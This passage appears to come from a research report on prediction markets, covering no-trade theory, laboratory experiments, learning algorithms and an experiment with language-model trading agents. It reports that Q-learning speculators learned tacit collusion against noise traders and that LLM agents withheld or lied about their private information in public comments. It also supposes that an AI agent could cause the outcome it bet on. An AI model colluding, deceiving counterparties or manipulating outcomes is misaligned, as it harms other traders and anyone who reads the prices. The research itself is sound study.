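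Suppose Leave has won and the market opens at zero. The first trader knows the vote went ahead and puts the chance of Leave somewhere between 0% and 50%. Zero is in his range, so he doesn't trade. He also wouldn't trade if the government had cancelled the vote, so the second trader learns nothing from him. Her range is the same as his, so she doesn't trade either. The price stays at zero although the contract is worth a dollar.

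If the market opens at 30 cents, the first trader still does nothing, but his inaction is now informative because he would have sold down to zero if the government had cancelled the vote. The second trader can rule out both a cancellation and a win for Remain, so she moves the price to a dollar. At an opening price of zero, the market in this example fails however little the beliefs differ, as long as one of them rules out Leave.

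Galanis and colleagues call a contract strongly separable if, whatever has become public and whatever the price, there is a remaining state in which some trader would know for certain that the contract is worth more than the price, or that it is worth less. A contract on whether the referendum takes place qualifies, because the first trader always knows its value. Strongly separable contracts work for both myopic and strategic traders. But when there are three or more possible states, no contract is strongly separable for every division of information among the traders, so a sponsor who doesn't know how the information is divided can't guarantee that a contract will work.

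An experiment in Paris tested the theory with 288 people, who traded in pairs on the colour of a ball drawn from an imaginary urn. The contract paid 100 points if the ball was red. One trader in each pair learned whether the ball was blue, and the other learned whether it was green. Some pairs knew that the urn held 30 balls of each colour, while others knew only that it held between 0 and 30 red ones.

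When the ball was red and the opening price was zero, the median final price was 30 points too low for pairs who knew the mix and 50 points too low for pairs who didn't. This difference was statistically significant, but the difference was not significant when the opening price was 50 or when the contract was strongly separable. This fits the theory, but the evidence that the opening price matters is indirect. Among pairs who didn't know the mix, the median error on red was 50 points at both opening prices. Even pairs who knew the mix had a median error of 30 points, although the theory predicts no error for traders with precise beliefs.

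### Traders paid to move the price

A trader may also want a particular price. Suppose the drug's maker wants investors to see a high chance of approval. The LMSR price is 63 cents, the value that Ann's and Ben's reports support, and the company buys until the price reaches 90 cents.

The company loses $25.68 on average by doing this, and whoever moves the price back to 63 cents expects to gain the same amount, so the company is in effect adding to the subsidy. Its average loss is slightly more than the sponsor pays on average for both reports. The company can push the price again, but each push costs as much as the last.

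*A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) studies this in a version of Kyle's model. The manipulator cares about both the price and profit, and the other traders are unsure what price it wants. On average, the manipulator's target has no effect on the price. If everyone expects the company to push upwards, they discount its buying. But they can't predict how far it will push, and that uncertainty works like noise trading. It raises the return to being informed, so it can make the price more accurate on average. Hanson goes further in *Rah Price Manipulators*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, where he expects markets to become more accurate as more rich manipulators take an interest.

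The argument assumes that other traders can tell manipulation from news and have the money and time to respond. If Ben thinks the buyer at 90 cents may have seen a third report, he won't sell enough to bring the price back to 63 cents. Correcting the price also requires a deposit of $35.42. And if the company buys a second before the market closes, the sponsor reads the false price.

The evidence on manipulation is also mixed. Galanis and colleagues note that most studies have found little sign of successful manipulation, but that a manipulator moved the price in one real market and uninformed traders have successfully manipulated some laboratory markets.

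Hanson and Oprea's result doesn't cover a trader who can change the outcome. An employee who bets that a product will ship late can make it late. An AI agent that trades on whether a project will finish on time while also working on it could do the same, and its information would then be accurate because it had caused the delay.

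## Experiments with human traders and with programmed traders

Ann and Ben refuse to bet with each other because each considers what the other's offer reveals. Economists have tested whether real people reason this way by setting up laboratory markets where, in theory, no one has a reason to trade, and counting the trades.

### How often people trade when they should not

*On The Cognitive Foundations of Trade* (Magnani and Oprea, 2026) reports the simplest test, which matched 250 online participants in pairs. One person in each pair owned a red object and the other a blue one. One object was worth $10 and the other $2, and each person received a private clue about which was worth $10. Each clue was right 70% of the time. They swapped only if both agreed, and a swap cost each person $2.

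If your clue points to the other person's object, then going by that clue alone, your object is worth $4.40 on average and the other $7.60, so a swap gains you $1.20 after the $2 fee. But a sensible partner will agree only if her clue points to your object. The two clues then cancel, both objects are worth $6 on average, and swapping loses you the fee. In the experiment, 66% of people whose clue pointed to the other object agreed to swap.

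Magnani and Oprea then showed people both clues, so that nobody had to work out the partner's. When the clues conflicted, 32% of people agreed to swap if their own clue favoured it, but only 18% agreed if the partner's clue did, although the evidence was equally balanced. People therefore gave their own clue too much weight, and some chose almost at random. The largest single cause was that between 33% and 54% of participants drew no inference from their partner's willingness to swap.

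Several other explanations failed. People who had answered every question about the rules correctly traded as often as the rest, as did those who thought highly of their partners' intelligence. People who scored well on a reasoning test traded slightly more. Overconfidence did not explain the result either. When the accuracy of each person's clue depended on their test score, the share who followed their own clue over their partner's rose from 32% to 50%, but those who expected to outscore their partners were no more likely to follow their own clue.

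Magnani and Oprea suspect that people leave out the inference to save effort. If so, an AI agent that can take another step of reasoning with almost no effort might not make the same mistake. But the finding about test scores suggests that a trader can be capable of the inference without making it.

These participants made their decisions without feedback. In an earlier experiment, reported in *No Trade* (Carrillo and Palfrey, 2007), 86 Princeton students traded for 20 rounds with changing partners and saw their partner's information after each round. A seller owned an asset that a buyer could purchase. Each saw a private number between 0 and 100, and the asset's value was the average, the minimum or the maximum of the two numbers, depending on the session. The two numbers together fixed the value exactly, so nobody could have traded to share risk.

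Theory predicts no trade, but trade occurred in 17% to 32% of cases, depending on the session's rules. Carrillo and Palfrey report 19% to 35% in the version they published in 2011. These rates are high considering that the buyer's number was below the seller's in about half of the pairs, and even naive traders in those pairs would rarely have agreed on a price.

The sellers usually lost money. Suppose the asset's value is the average of the seller's and buyer's numbers, and a seller who sees 40 assumes that the buyer's number is about 50. She values the asset at 45 and asks 55, expecting a profit of 10. A buyer who likewise assumes that her number is about 50 accepts only if his own is above 60. The numbers of such buyers average 80, so the asset she sells is worth 60 on average, and she loses an average of 5. In the sessions closest to this example, sellers would have made 13.9 points per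 round if buyers had accepted every offer, but they lost 4.6 points on each offer that buyers did accept.

Carrillo and Palfrey explain much of this with "cursed" beliefs, in which a trader behaves as if other people's actions did not depend on what those people know. The explanation fits the sellers' prices and the buyers' decisions reasonably well. Traders did not clearly improve over twenty rounds with feedback, perhaps because everyone played both roles and gained as a buyer much of what they lost as a seller.

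### Learning to stop

People can learn not to trade. In *No-Trade in the Laboratory* (2008), Angrisani, Guarino and colleagues ran seven versions of a market with 280 people at University College London. The asset's value, up to 100 pence, was the sum of two clues and some random noise. Participants first spent 30 rounds predicting the value, seeing one clue and then both, so they knew how much the missing clue mattered. Then they traded for 30 rounds. Each person saw one clue, posted a buying price and a selling price, and could trade with each of four people who had seen the other clue.

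In some markets, one side's gain was the other side's loss. In others, the experimenters paid both sides 5 pence for every trade, which gave them a reason to trade. The table shows the share of possible trades that took place in the markets with the least noise.

| Rounds | 1–5 | 6–10 | 11–15 | 16–20 | 21–25 | 26–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payment for trading | 30.0% | 22.5% | 20.3% | 17.8% | 14.2% | 7.3% |
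| 5 pence each per trade | 35.0% | 20.7% | 35.7% | 38.5% | 31.2% | 30.7% |

The two markets began at similar levels, so people did not work out the no-trade outcome in advance but learned from losses. After losing money, participants widened the gap between their buying and selling prices, and the average gap in the market without payments grew from 24 to 39 pence. They learned faster when the clues explained more of the value and noise less, probably because it was harder to blame a loss on bad luck.

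Angrisani and colleagues doubt that the remaining trade should be measured against zero, because their participants had come to a market and been asked for prices, and some may have traded out of boredom. For comparison, they ran markets in which one or both sides saw both clues.

They also calculated what an outsider with a private clue could have earned by trading with the participants. These potential earnings were small and shrank over time, mainly because fewer participants were willing to trade. The prices at which people still traded reflected only slightly more private information than before. The participants learned to protect themselves from better-informed traders, which is easier than learning what those traders knew.

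### How many steps people reason

A trader may need to make more than one inference before he declines a bet. In Milgrom and Stokey's example with five signals, the backer who sees "3 or 4" turns down the bet only if he follows the argument through three steps.

Experimenters have used games of this kind to count the steps of reasoning people take. Angrisani and colleagues report that participants in one study bet frequently and reduced their betting only slowly. When Ylva Søvik repeated the study with higher stakes, people bet much less, and their choices were consistent with two to four steps.

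Other experiments measure the number of reasoning steps without using a market. Roberto Weber's 2001 study used the "dirty faces" game. Each player can see whether the others' faces are dirty but can't see her own, and everyone hears an announcement that at least one face is dirty. If only one face is dirty, its owner sees only clean faces and knows immediately that hers is the dirty one. If two are dirty, each owner sees one dirty face, expects that person to speak up and, when that person stays silent, concludes that her own face is dirty too. Each additional dirty face adds a step.

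Terri Kneeland's 2015 study arranged four players in a ring. Each player's payoff depended on her own choice and her neighbour's, and one player had a choice that was best whatever the others did. Kneeland changed that player's payoffs and observed how far round the ring other players' choices changed. When the best choice did not depend on anyone else, 93% of people made it, and 71% also took into account that their neighbour would do the same. 44% reasoned one step further, and 22% at least two steps further.

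By that count, fewer than half of people would reach the third step in the backer's reasoning. Galanis concludes from this literature that most people manage no more than two steps. Two steps are enough to turn down the swap in Magnani and Oprea's experiment, where a trader only has to infer what a partner's agreement implies. Two out of three people mistakenly accepted the swap anyway, so people can reason less deeply when trading than their maximum depth in a reasoning puzzle suggests.

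### When prices gather private information

A market can produce an accurate price even if some of its traders reason badly. Charles Plott and Shyam Sunder tested this in 1988 with a design that many later experiments borrowed. In one of their markets, a certificate paid 50, 240 or 490 francs, an invented currency, depending on a random draw. Half the traders received a clue ruling out one of the two wrong values, and the other half received a clue ruling out the other. No single trader knew the value, but the two clues together revealed it.

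Suppose the true value is 50. Traders who know that it is not 240 estimate the certificate's average value at 270, and those who know that it is not 490 estimate it at 145. If everyone acts only on their own clue, the first group bids the price up to about 270. A trader can do better by considering what the others know. Anyone who had ruled out 50 would value the certificate at 365 and would be buying at 300. If nobody is buying at that price, then nobody has ruled out 50, so the value must be 50.

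Plott and Sunder ran 11 sessions with three kinds of market. Prices reflected the traders' combined information when a single certificate paid everyone the same, and also when each of the three outcomes had its own certificate, even though payments then differed between people. Prices did not reflect that information when a single certificate paid different people different amounts. Plott and Sunder concluded that markets can pool private information but do not always do so. Later writers often cited the experiment as showing that markets pool private information, without that qualification.

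Thirty years later, Corgnet, Deck and colleagues (2022), in *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?*, repeated the two successful designs with 144 new participants and four times as much data, and largely failed to reproduce the results. In one example from the 2019 working paper by Corgnet and colleagues, the certificate for outcome X was worth 230 francs to the people who valued it most if X occurred, and nothing otherwise. The last time X occurred, the certificate's average price was 215 in the original market but 98 in the repeated sessions. Two rounds later, when X did not occur and the certificate was worthless, the price in the repeated sessions was still 78, so someone watching it would have learned almost nothing about X.

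The team then combined the two designs, so that each outcome had its own certificate and each certificate paid the same amount to any trader who held it. Corgnet and colleagues report that prices in these markets strongly supported the theory that traders infer one another's information from the price.

The design of the contracts is a likely explanation. A trader who knows that X has not occurred can act on that clue directly by selling the X certificate. Other traders can also see why she is selling if the certificate pays everyone the same, whereas if payments differ, she might be selling only because it pays her less than it pays others. Ordinary event contracts also cover single outcomes and pay every holder the same, which is encouraging for information markets. The test was a favourable one, however, because the two clues together always settled the question and each clue ruled out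 one outcome completely, whereas an analyst who has read one chapter of a drug's trial documents can rarely rule out any outcome.

Other laboratory studies suggest that partial aggregation is typical. *How much information is incorporated in financial asset prices?* (Page and Siemroth, 2021) developed a way to estimate how much of the traders' information reaches the price, and applied it to 664 markets from five studies that recorded exactly what each trader knew. Prices reflected almost all of the public information but less than half of the private information. If half of the evidence in two favourable reports reached the price, Ann and Ben's market would stop at 80 cents instead of 94.

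Some of this loss may come from the trading rules. In an auction, a trader who posts an offer must wait for someone to accept it, so information can stay out of the price because an order went unfilled. Galanis prefers an automated market maker for experiments because it removes this explanation. He also describes two studies of people trading outside the laboratory. Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi moved the prices of 817 prediction markets at random and could still detect the effect 60 days later. Peter Bossaerts and colleagues studied markets that used the LMSR and found that informed traders were a small minority, that only they earned what an informed trader should earn, and that markets with such traders forecast better than those without them.

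### Traders that bid at random

Experiments with people do not show how much of a market's success comes from its traders and how much from its rules. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (1993), Dhananjay Gode and Sunder studied this question by replacing people with programs that could not reason.

The experiments used a double auction, in which buyers post bids, sellers post asks, and a trade takes place when a bid meets an ask. Each buyer knew how much a unit was worth to her, and each seller knew what a unit cost him. The "zero-intelligence" programs chose prices at random between 1 and 200. They remembered nothing, learned nothing and did not try to make a profit. In one version, a buyer could not bid more than her value and a seller could not ask less than his cost, so neither could make a losing trade.

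Gode and Sunder measured efficiency, the traders' total gain as a share of the greatest possible total. Averaged over five markets, the random programs reached 98.7% and human traders 97.6%. Without the ban on losing trades, the average for random programs fell to 78.3%. Most of the efficiency therefore came from the rules of the auction. A buyer who values a unit at 150 can bid higher than one who values it at 105, and often does even when both bid at random, so units tend to go to the buyers who value them most.

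This result has little bearing on information markets, because the buyers and sellers had private values. Nothing a seller knew could change what the good was worth to a buyer, and a trade created a gain whenever the buyer's value exceeded the seller's cost. An event contract, by contrast, pays the same to whoever holds it, so trading cannot change the traders' total payoff. By Gode and Sunder's measure, a market in event contracts would always be 100% efficient, however inaccurate its prices were.

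Bidding at random doesn't bring the price to the value that the traders' combined information supports. Suppose Ann and Ben each have a favourable report that is right 80% of the time, and that programs trade for them, buying at random prices below their own estimate and selling at random prices above it. Both estimates are 80 cents, so neither program ever bids more than 80, although the two reports together justify 94. If Ben's report is unfavourable instead, his estimate is 20 cents, and the programs may trade at any price between 20 and 80. The correct value is then 50, and at any other price one of the traders has an expected loss given both reports. The price can reach 94 cents only if at least one trader learns from what the other does.

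### Programs trading against people

*Agent-Human Interactions in the Continuous Double Auction* (Das, Hanson, Kephart and Tesauro, 2001) describes the first laboratory experiment in which people and trading programs bought and sold in the same auction. The four researchers worked at IBM, and Hanson is James Hanson, not Robin Hanson.

In each market six people traded with six programs, again with private values. The programs followed more refined rules than Gode and Sunder's programs did. One kind adjusted its profit margin after observing which offers succeeded. The other used recent trades to estimate how likely other traders were to accept a given price, and chose the price with the highest expected profit.

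In markets that mixed people and programs, the programs earned about 20% more than the people. This surprised the researchers, because earlier markets made up only of people, or only of programs, had come close to perfect efficiency, which leaves little room for one group to do better. Trading in the mixed markets also continued at prices far from the level where supply met demand, whereas prices in the earlier markets had usually settled there.

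The experiment shows that results from a market with one kind of trader may not carry over to a mixed one, which matters for exchanges where people and AI agents trade together. It can't show whether either side is good at learning from the other's trades, because the market had private values and the programs only needed to learn which prices others would accept. In an information market, an agent also has to work out why someone accepted a price.

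### Algorithms that learn to hold back

More recent simulations use learning algorithms in markets where some traders know more than others. Most of these simulations use Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. The algorithm keeps a running estimate of how well each action pays in each situation. It usually takes the action with the best estimate, occasionally tries another at random, and updates the estimate with the result.

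Jean-Edouard Colliard, Thierry Foucault and Stefano Lovo, in *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets* (2025), used Q-learning for market makers, whose clients may know more than they do. To see what competition should produce, suppose half of a dealer's customers are gamblers who always buy, and the other half are people like Ann, who buy only when an 80% report is favourable. A third of purchases then come from informed buyers, and the contracts sold are worth

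(1/3 × 0.80) + (2/3 × 0.50) = 0.60

on average. Two competing dealers should undercut each other until both charge 60 cents.

The algorithms learned part of this. They raised their prices to allow for better-informed clients and adjusted them in the right direction after each trade, but they still charged more than the competitive price. The markup shrank as the number of dealers grew, and it tended to be smaller when clients had more private information. As trading revealed that information, the quotes became less competitive. In the example, a dealer who charged 65 cents would earn 5 cents per contract, and someone who read the asking price as a probability would overestimate it by 5 points. An LMSR avoids this problem because its sponsor fixes the pricing formula in advance and does not try to profit from it.

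Informed traders can hold back as well. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji programmed speculators to trade using Q-learning in a repeated version of Kyle's model, where informed traders submit orders alongside noise traders. Two speculators who know that an asset is underpriced would normally compete to buy it, pushing the price towards its true value. If both buy less, the price stays lower and together they earn more at the noise traders' expense. The algorithms learned to do this without communicating or being told to cooperate. Galanis notes that this makes the market less competitive and less efficient.

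Dou, Goldstein and Ji found two ways in which this happens. When there is little noise trading, the algorithms can tell from the price whether a rival has bought more than usual. They learn to respond with a spell of aggressive trading, which makes the extra buying costly for the rival. When there is a lot of noise trading, the algorithms can't detect a rival's orders, but they still hold back because of a flaw in how they learn. An aggressive order sometimes loses money by bad luck. The algorithm then lowers its estimate of how profitable that action is and rarely tries it again, so the estimate goes uncorrected. All the speculators become too cautious in the same way, and they all profit from it.

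Ostrovsky left open whether several informed traders might cooperate to keep a price wrong. Dou, Goldstein and Ji's simulations show that simple algorithms can do so in a related market. This doesn't contradict Ostrovsky's theorem, because their speculators trade repeatedly on new information against a steady supply of noise traders, while in his version of the model the noise trading dies away before the close.

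A subsidised market also changes what traders can gain by cooperating. In an LMSR, the traders' total profit depends only on the first and last prices, and on average it is highest when the last price reflects everything they know. A group that cooperated perfectly would therefore want the final price to be right, but it would have no reason to hurry, so the price could remain uninformative until shortly before the close.

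Neither simulation shows what agents that reason would do. A Q-learning speculator has no model of its rivals, and it learns its strategy over a very large number of similar rounds. An agent trading on whether a particular drug will win approval gets no such practice. It may avoid the habits that these algorithms learn from bad luck. But it could also work out in a single round that restraint is profitable, or agree on restraint with the other agents if they can exchange messages.

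## A controlled experiment with three language-model traders

Unlike a Q-learning algorithm, a language model might reason about what a rival must have seen. Galanis ran 4,076 small markets to test whether it does.

In every market, three AI agents traded a contract that paid £1 if an invented company made a quarterly profit above £1 million. Whether it paid depended on sales in three countries, A, B and C. In each country, sales had an independent 50% chance of passing their target. Every agent's prompt included these rules, which gave the agents a common prior. Each agent also received private information about sales in one or two of the countries. Together, the agents always had enough information to determine whether the contract would pay.

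Each agent started with £1,000 and traded in a fixed order through an LMSR with b = 100. On its turn an agent could buy or sell "Yes" or "No" contracts, or do nothing.

### Four ways to divide the information

Galanis designed four increasingly difficult information structures. The last column of the table shows the price after each agent's first turn if every agent moves the price to its own estimate and knows that the others do the same.

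| Structure | Contract pays if | Each agent learns about | Countries that passed | Prices after each turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | at least two countries pass | one country | A, B, C | 75p, £1, £1 |
| Medium | all three pass | one country | A, B | 25p, 50p, 0 |
| Hard | all three pass | one country | A, B, C | 25p, 50p, £1 |
| Very Hard | exactly two pass | the two others | A, B, C | 50p, 50p, 0 |

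In the Easy structure with an opening price of 50p, the first agent knows that A passed, so the contract pays unless B and C both missed. The contract is 75% likely to pay, so the agent buys until the price is 75p. If A had missed, the price would have gone to 25p. The second agent can therefore tell that A passed, and it knows that B passed, so it moves the price to £1, and the third agent has nothing to add.

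In the Hard structure the third agent has to interpret two earlier trades. If either A or B had not passed, one of the first two agents would have known that the contract was worthless and sold it down to zero. Neither agent did, so A and B both passed, and the third agent already knows that C passed. The opening price was 30p, 50p or 70p, depending on the market, so even an agent with good news about A has to sell to bring the price down to 25p. An agent that treats every fall in price as bad news will misread this trade.

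The Medium structure differs only in that C missed its target. The third agent sees this and knows that the contract is worthless whatever the others did. Because the third agent always trades last, a Medium market can end at the right price even if no agent learns anything from another.

The Very Hard structure is a version of the dirty faces game, with "passed" in place of "dirty". Each agent knows about the other two countries but not its own, and the contract pays only if exactly two passed. All three did, so it is worthless. The reasoning goes as follows:

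1. The first agent sees that B and C passed. The contract pays if A missed and is worthless if A passed, so the agent sets the price at 50p. If B and C had both missed, at most one country could have passed and the price would have gone to zero. Everyone now knows that B and C did not both miss.
2. The second agent sees that A and C passed. By the same argument as before, it leaves the price at 50p.
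3. The third agent sees that A and B passed, and asks what the second agent would have done if C had missed. That agent would have known from the first trade that B must have passed. It would also have known that A passed, so it would have counted exactly two and moved the price to £1. It left the price alone, so C must have passed.
4. All three countries passed, and the third agent sells the contract down to zero.

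The second agent's inaction resolves the question because it leaves the price unchanged but rules out some of the possibilities that were consistent with that price.

All four contracts are separable, so by Ostrovsky's theorem rational traders should bring each price to the right value, however hard the reasoning is.

### The teams and the conditions

Twelve teams took part in the first wave, in January 2026. Eight consisted of three copies of one model, and four mixed different models. The models ranged from gemma3:4b, a small open model that runs on a local machine, to Gemini 3 Flash, which Google had released the month before. Galanis measured their capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and the team averages ran from 7 to 46.

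Every team traded in each structure, in markets of three, six or nine rounds, where a round is one agent's turn. The opening price was 30p, 50p or 70p, and agents could post public comments in half of the markets. The prompt gave the agents either a myopic goal or a strategic one. These conditions make 144 combinations, or 1,728 markets for twelve teams. A coding error produced 44 extra markets, which Galanis kept, so the first wave has 1,772.

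A second wave of 1,728 markets repeated the design, but the prompt also included a summary of the first wave's results and the other agents' capability scores. The third wave, in April 2026, had 576 markets with newer and stronger models. One team was all GPT-5.4, one all Claude Opus 4.6 and one all Gemini 3.1 Pro, and a fourth had one of each model.

A language model keeps no memory between calls, so a program wrote a new prompt for every turn. Each prompt contained the rules, the agent's private information, the history of trades and comments, the agent's holdings, and any private notes the agent had written on earlier turns.

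### How often the price was right

In the first wave, the median market probability of the true outcome was about 98% in both the Easy and Medium structures. It fell to about 75% in the Hard structure and to 50%, no better than chance, in the Very Hard one.

The next table gives the share of markets that ended within 10p of the right price.

| Structure | First wave, all 12 teams | First wave, 4 most capable teams | April 2026, 4 frontier teams |
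|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 68.5% | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| Medium | 69.3% | 86.8% | 100% |
| Hard | 44.0% | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Very Hard | 18.7% | 22.2% | 16.7% |

The perfect score in the Medium structure is weak evidence of aggregation, because the last agent only had to act on its own information. The Hard structure is a better test because, under the same rules, the last agent has to rely on the earlier trades. There the frontier teams got the price right only half the time. In another 18.8% of Hard markets they ended more than 90p away from the right price, slightly more often than the four best teams of January (16.0%).

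The Very Hard structure is the only one in which the frontier teams did no better than the older ones, but they failed differently. The share of Very Hard markets that ended more than 90p from the right price fell from 30.3% in the first wave to 10.4% for the frontier teams, while the share that ended between 40p and 60p rose from 37.6% to 66.0%. Galanis calls this failure benign for a trader but unhelpful for someone who reads the price to learn the answer.

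The difficulty ranking is less certain than it looks because each structure used only one set of signals. The right answer was therefore "Yes" in every Easy and Hard market and "No" in every Medium and Very Hard one, so an agent that habitually bought "Yes" would seem to reason well in the Hard structure and badly in the Very Hard one. The least capable teams seem to have had this habit. Their prices drifted towards 75p in both structures, and Galanis attributes their apparent success in the Hard one to noisy trading. Running each structure with all eight combinations of signals would separate the difficulty of the reasoning from a bias towards one answer.

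Capability helped mainly by preventing very large errors. Across the first wave, teams with higher scores had a much lower average log error, which is the penalty that the logarithmic rule gives the final price, but the median market hardly changed. The size of the effect on the average is doubtful because the worst markets have a log error of 34.5, which corresponds to a price of exactly zero for the true outcome. Three agents with £1,000 each cannot push an LMSR with b = 100 that far, so the recorded prices must include some rounding, and the averages overstate how bad the worst markets were. This rounding doesn't affect the medians or the shares in the table.

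### Why the hardest markets stop at 50p

In the Very Hard structure, each agent knows that two countries passed but doesn't know about the third, so an agent that ignored everyone else's trades would price the contract at 50p. Two-thirds of the frontier markets ended near that price. This suggests that the agents correctly worked out what their own information implied but learned nothing from the others' trades.

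Ignoring the others is not necessarily a mistake. The third agent's argument depends on the second agent being clever enough to move the price to £1 if C had missed. Suppose the second agent would have overlooked this half the time and left the price at 50p. Then an unchanged price is only weak evidence that C passed, and the contract is worth

0.5 / (1 + 0.5) ≈ 33p.

If the second agent would have overlooked it 80% of the time, the contract is worth 44p, and a careful third agent should barely move the price. Three copies of a model that often fails at the second step would be right not to rely on one another. The experiment can't distinguish an agent that can't follow the argument from one that doubts its partners. Checking the agents' private notes for either explanation could help tell them apart.

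The agents had probably encountered the puzzle before. *History of the Muddy Children Puzzle* (2026) traces the usual version, which has muddy children, through two centuries of publications. Each model described the puzzle fairly accurately when Galanis asked it to in a separate session. But in the comments and notes that Galanis looked at, no agent connected the puzzle to the market. Describing a famous puzzle is easier than recognising it in a story about sales figures. *Beyond Memorization* (2026) tries to distinguish recall from reasoning by changing the puzzle, for example by having the father announce that at least eight of ten children are muddy.

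Galanis concludes that the models struggle when a market requires more than two levels of reasoning about others, which is close to the limit that experiments have found in people. The comparison is indirect because no people traded in these markets. The human limit comes from other experiments, which used dirty-faces games and ring games.

More recent evidence suggests that the number of reasoning steps may not be the main obstacle. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Qwen 3.6 and Gemma 4 in four games where each move shows how many steps the player has reasoned. In one game, two players each ask for an amount from 50 to 70 and receive it. A player also gets a bonus of 24 for asking for exactly 2 less than the other, or 8 for exactly 1 less. A player who doesn't think about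 the other asks for 70. One who expects the other to ask for 70 asks for 68, one who expects 68 asks for 66, and so on down to 50 after ten steps.

When the prompt described how deeply the opponent reasoned, every model came within one step of the correct depth in more than 80% of trials in every game, at depths of up to ten. In the other half of the experiment, the models had to work out the opponent's depth from 30 of its past moves. Even when those moves contained little noise, accuracy varied widely by game. The models found the exact depth in 80% to 91% of trials in the game above, but in fewer than 3% in a bargaining game. They did better when they wrote down what the opponent expected *them* to do. Sonnet 4.6 was right 40% of the time when it did this and 19% when it didn't, but it did this in only 6% of trials.

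So these models can follow a long chain of reasoning when someone sets it out for them, but they have more trouble inferring another player's thinking from its behaviour. The third agent in a Very Hard market has to make that kind of inference. The parallel is loose, since players in the games have to infer how sophisticated an opponent is, while the third agent has to infer what another trader has seen.

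### What the agents told each other

In the markets that allowed comments, the agents could have avoided this reasoning if each had truthfully posted its private information, because everyone would then have known the answer. But allowing comments made no measurable difference to accuracy, even though the experiment was large enough to detect a fairly small effect on the average error.

The agents mostly kept their information to themselves. Their private notes averaged 83.5 words and their public comments 40. Galanis had Gemini 3 Flash judge whether each comment revealed the agent's private information, left it out or stated the opposite. Agents were more likely to withhold or lie in the three harder structures, where sharing would have helped most, than in the Easy one. In an Easy market that Galanis reproduces, all three agents announced that high profits were likely, and none mentioned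 the sales figure it had seen.

The prompt gave the agents a reason to withhold information. It told them to maximise their own profit, and an agent that will trade again can lose by giving its information away. But their withholding was not very calculated. They were more open in rounds 3, 6 and 9, the three possible lengths of a market. The first and second agents were no more open on their own last turns than on other turns, apart from a weak effect for the first agent in six-round markets. The third agent was more open in round 6 of nine-round markets, although it had another turn to come.

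Galanis takes this as evidence that the agents don't plan backwards from the end, but the evidence is fairly weak. Rounds 3, 6 and 9 always belong to the third agent, so its position might explain its openness. Also, an agent neither gains nor loses by revealing its information on its last turn, so a perfectly rational agent might stay silent.

Telling agents to be strategic had no clear effect on the price or on their comments. That agrees with the theory, in which myopic and strategic traders both end at the right price, but it would also happen if the agents couldn't carry out a strategy. In the Hard structure, the test was too weak to detect an improvement even if it had eliminated the typical market's error. Longer markets were no more accurate than short ones.

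The opening price made little difference on average. But in the Very Hard structure, the worst markets were worse when they opened at 30p, even though that is closer to the right value of zero. This may be because the first agent then has to buy to bring the price up to 50p, and the others may take the purchase as good news.

The summary of earlier results in the second wave didn't improve accuracy either, but it made the agents more secretive. The gap between their private notes and public comments grew by about 15 words, and they withheld information and lied more often. The summary included the finding that comments have no effect on accuracy, which may have given the agents less reason to be open.

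### Plenty of trade, at a loss

In the first wave, the agents traded an average of 1,859 contracts per market, compared with about 1,115 if they had followed the price paths in the first table. On those paths nobody trades after the third round, because the price is already right. But the agents traded about 1,040 more contracts in nine-round markets than in three-round ones. Some of this extra trading may have been sensible, since an agent can profit by correcting a price that others have got wrong.

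The agents also lost an average of £46 each per market. If the price had always reached the right value, each would have gained £25. The LMSR took in £138 per market, but it would have paid out £75 if the agents had reasoned correctly.

Agents that traded first lost £58 on average, those that traded second lost £100, and those that traded third gained £20. Only Gemini 3 Flash made a profit overall. An agent earned about £14 more for every point on its own capability score and about £11 less for every point on its group's average, so money largely moved from weaker models to stronger ones.

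Poor reasoning about others explains only part of this. The first agent makes its opening trade with no earlier trades to infer anything from. In the Easy market that Galanis reproduces, the first agent correctly put the chance of "Yes" at 75%. With the price at 50p, it should have bought 110 contracts, for an expected profit of £13. It bought 534, which took the price to 99.5p and gave it an expected loss of £65. In its private note, it described this price as "still below my true belief". The answer happened to be "Yes", so the agent stood to make £69.

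The next two agents saw a price that the program displayed as £1.00, and each bought 500 more contracts. The second agent paid £499.52 for contracts that could pay at most £500, so it risked that amount to gain at most 48p. By the fourth round the price was right, but the first agent's mistake had caused almost all of the movement. If B and C had missed, the same trade would have moved the price to the wrong end of the scale.

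The prompt may have contributed to such mistakes. Galanis did not want to rely on the models' arithmetic, so the prompt listed how the price would change if the agent bought 1, 5, 10 or 20 contracts, or roughly a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of what it could afford. For an agent with £1,000 and an opening price of 50p, the list jumps from 20 contracts, which take the price to 55p, to about 267, which take it to 94p. The right purchase, 110 contracts, is between those two and was not listed.

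The prompt also told the agents to answer only with a structured record that put the size of the trade before the reasons for it. A model that doesn't reason before it answers would therefore have chosen its trade before writing any reasons. Filbry and colleagues' results for models that answer straight away suggest that a different format might have helped the older models in particular.

The frontier teams traded much less, at 1,105 contracts per market, almost the same as the theoretical figure. In three-round Very Hard markets they traded only 379, against about 1,046 in theory. More capable agents therefore seem less inclined to trade without good reason, as the no-trade theorems predict for rational traders.

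The experiment does not show that capable agents would trade with one another, because the subsidised market maker took the other side of every trade. The prompt also gave each agent £1,000 to trade with and asked it to decide whether to buy, sell or hold. Some of the trading may have happened only because the agents were invited to trade, as Angrisani and colleagues suspected of their participants. The experiment does show that a subsidy and a willingness to trade are not enough to make prices informative. The agents traded readily, but prices in the hardest cases still contained almost none of their combined information.

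### How far the results reach

With only three agents in a fixed order, the final price depends heavily on the last agent's judgement. In a larger market another trader might correct that agent's error, but there would also be more trades to interpret. The experiment had only nine rounds, whereas Ostrovsky's theorem assumes unlimited trading. The signals were as clean as Plott and Sunder's clues, and everyone knew who had seen what, so real markets could be harder. They could also be easier, because few real questions depend on what someone didn't do two turns ago.

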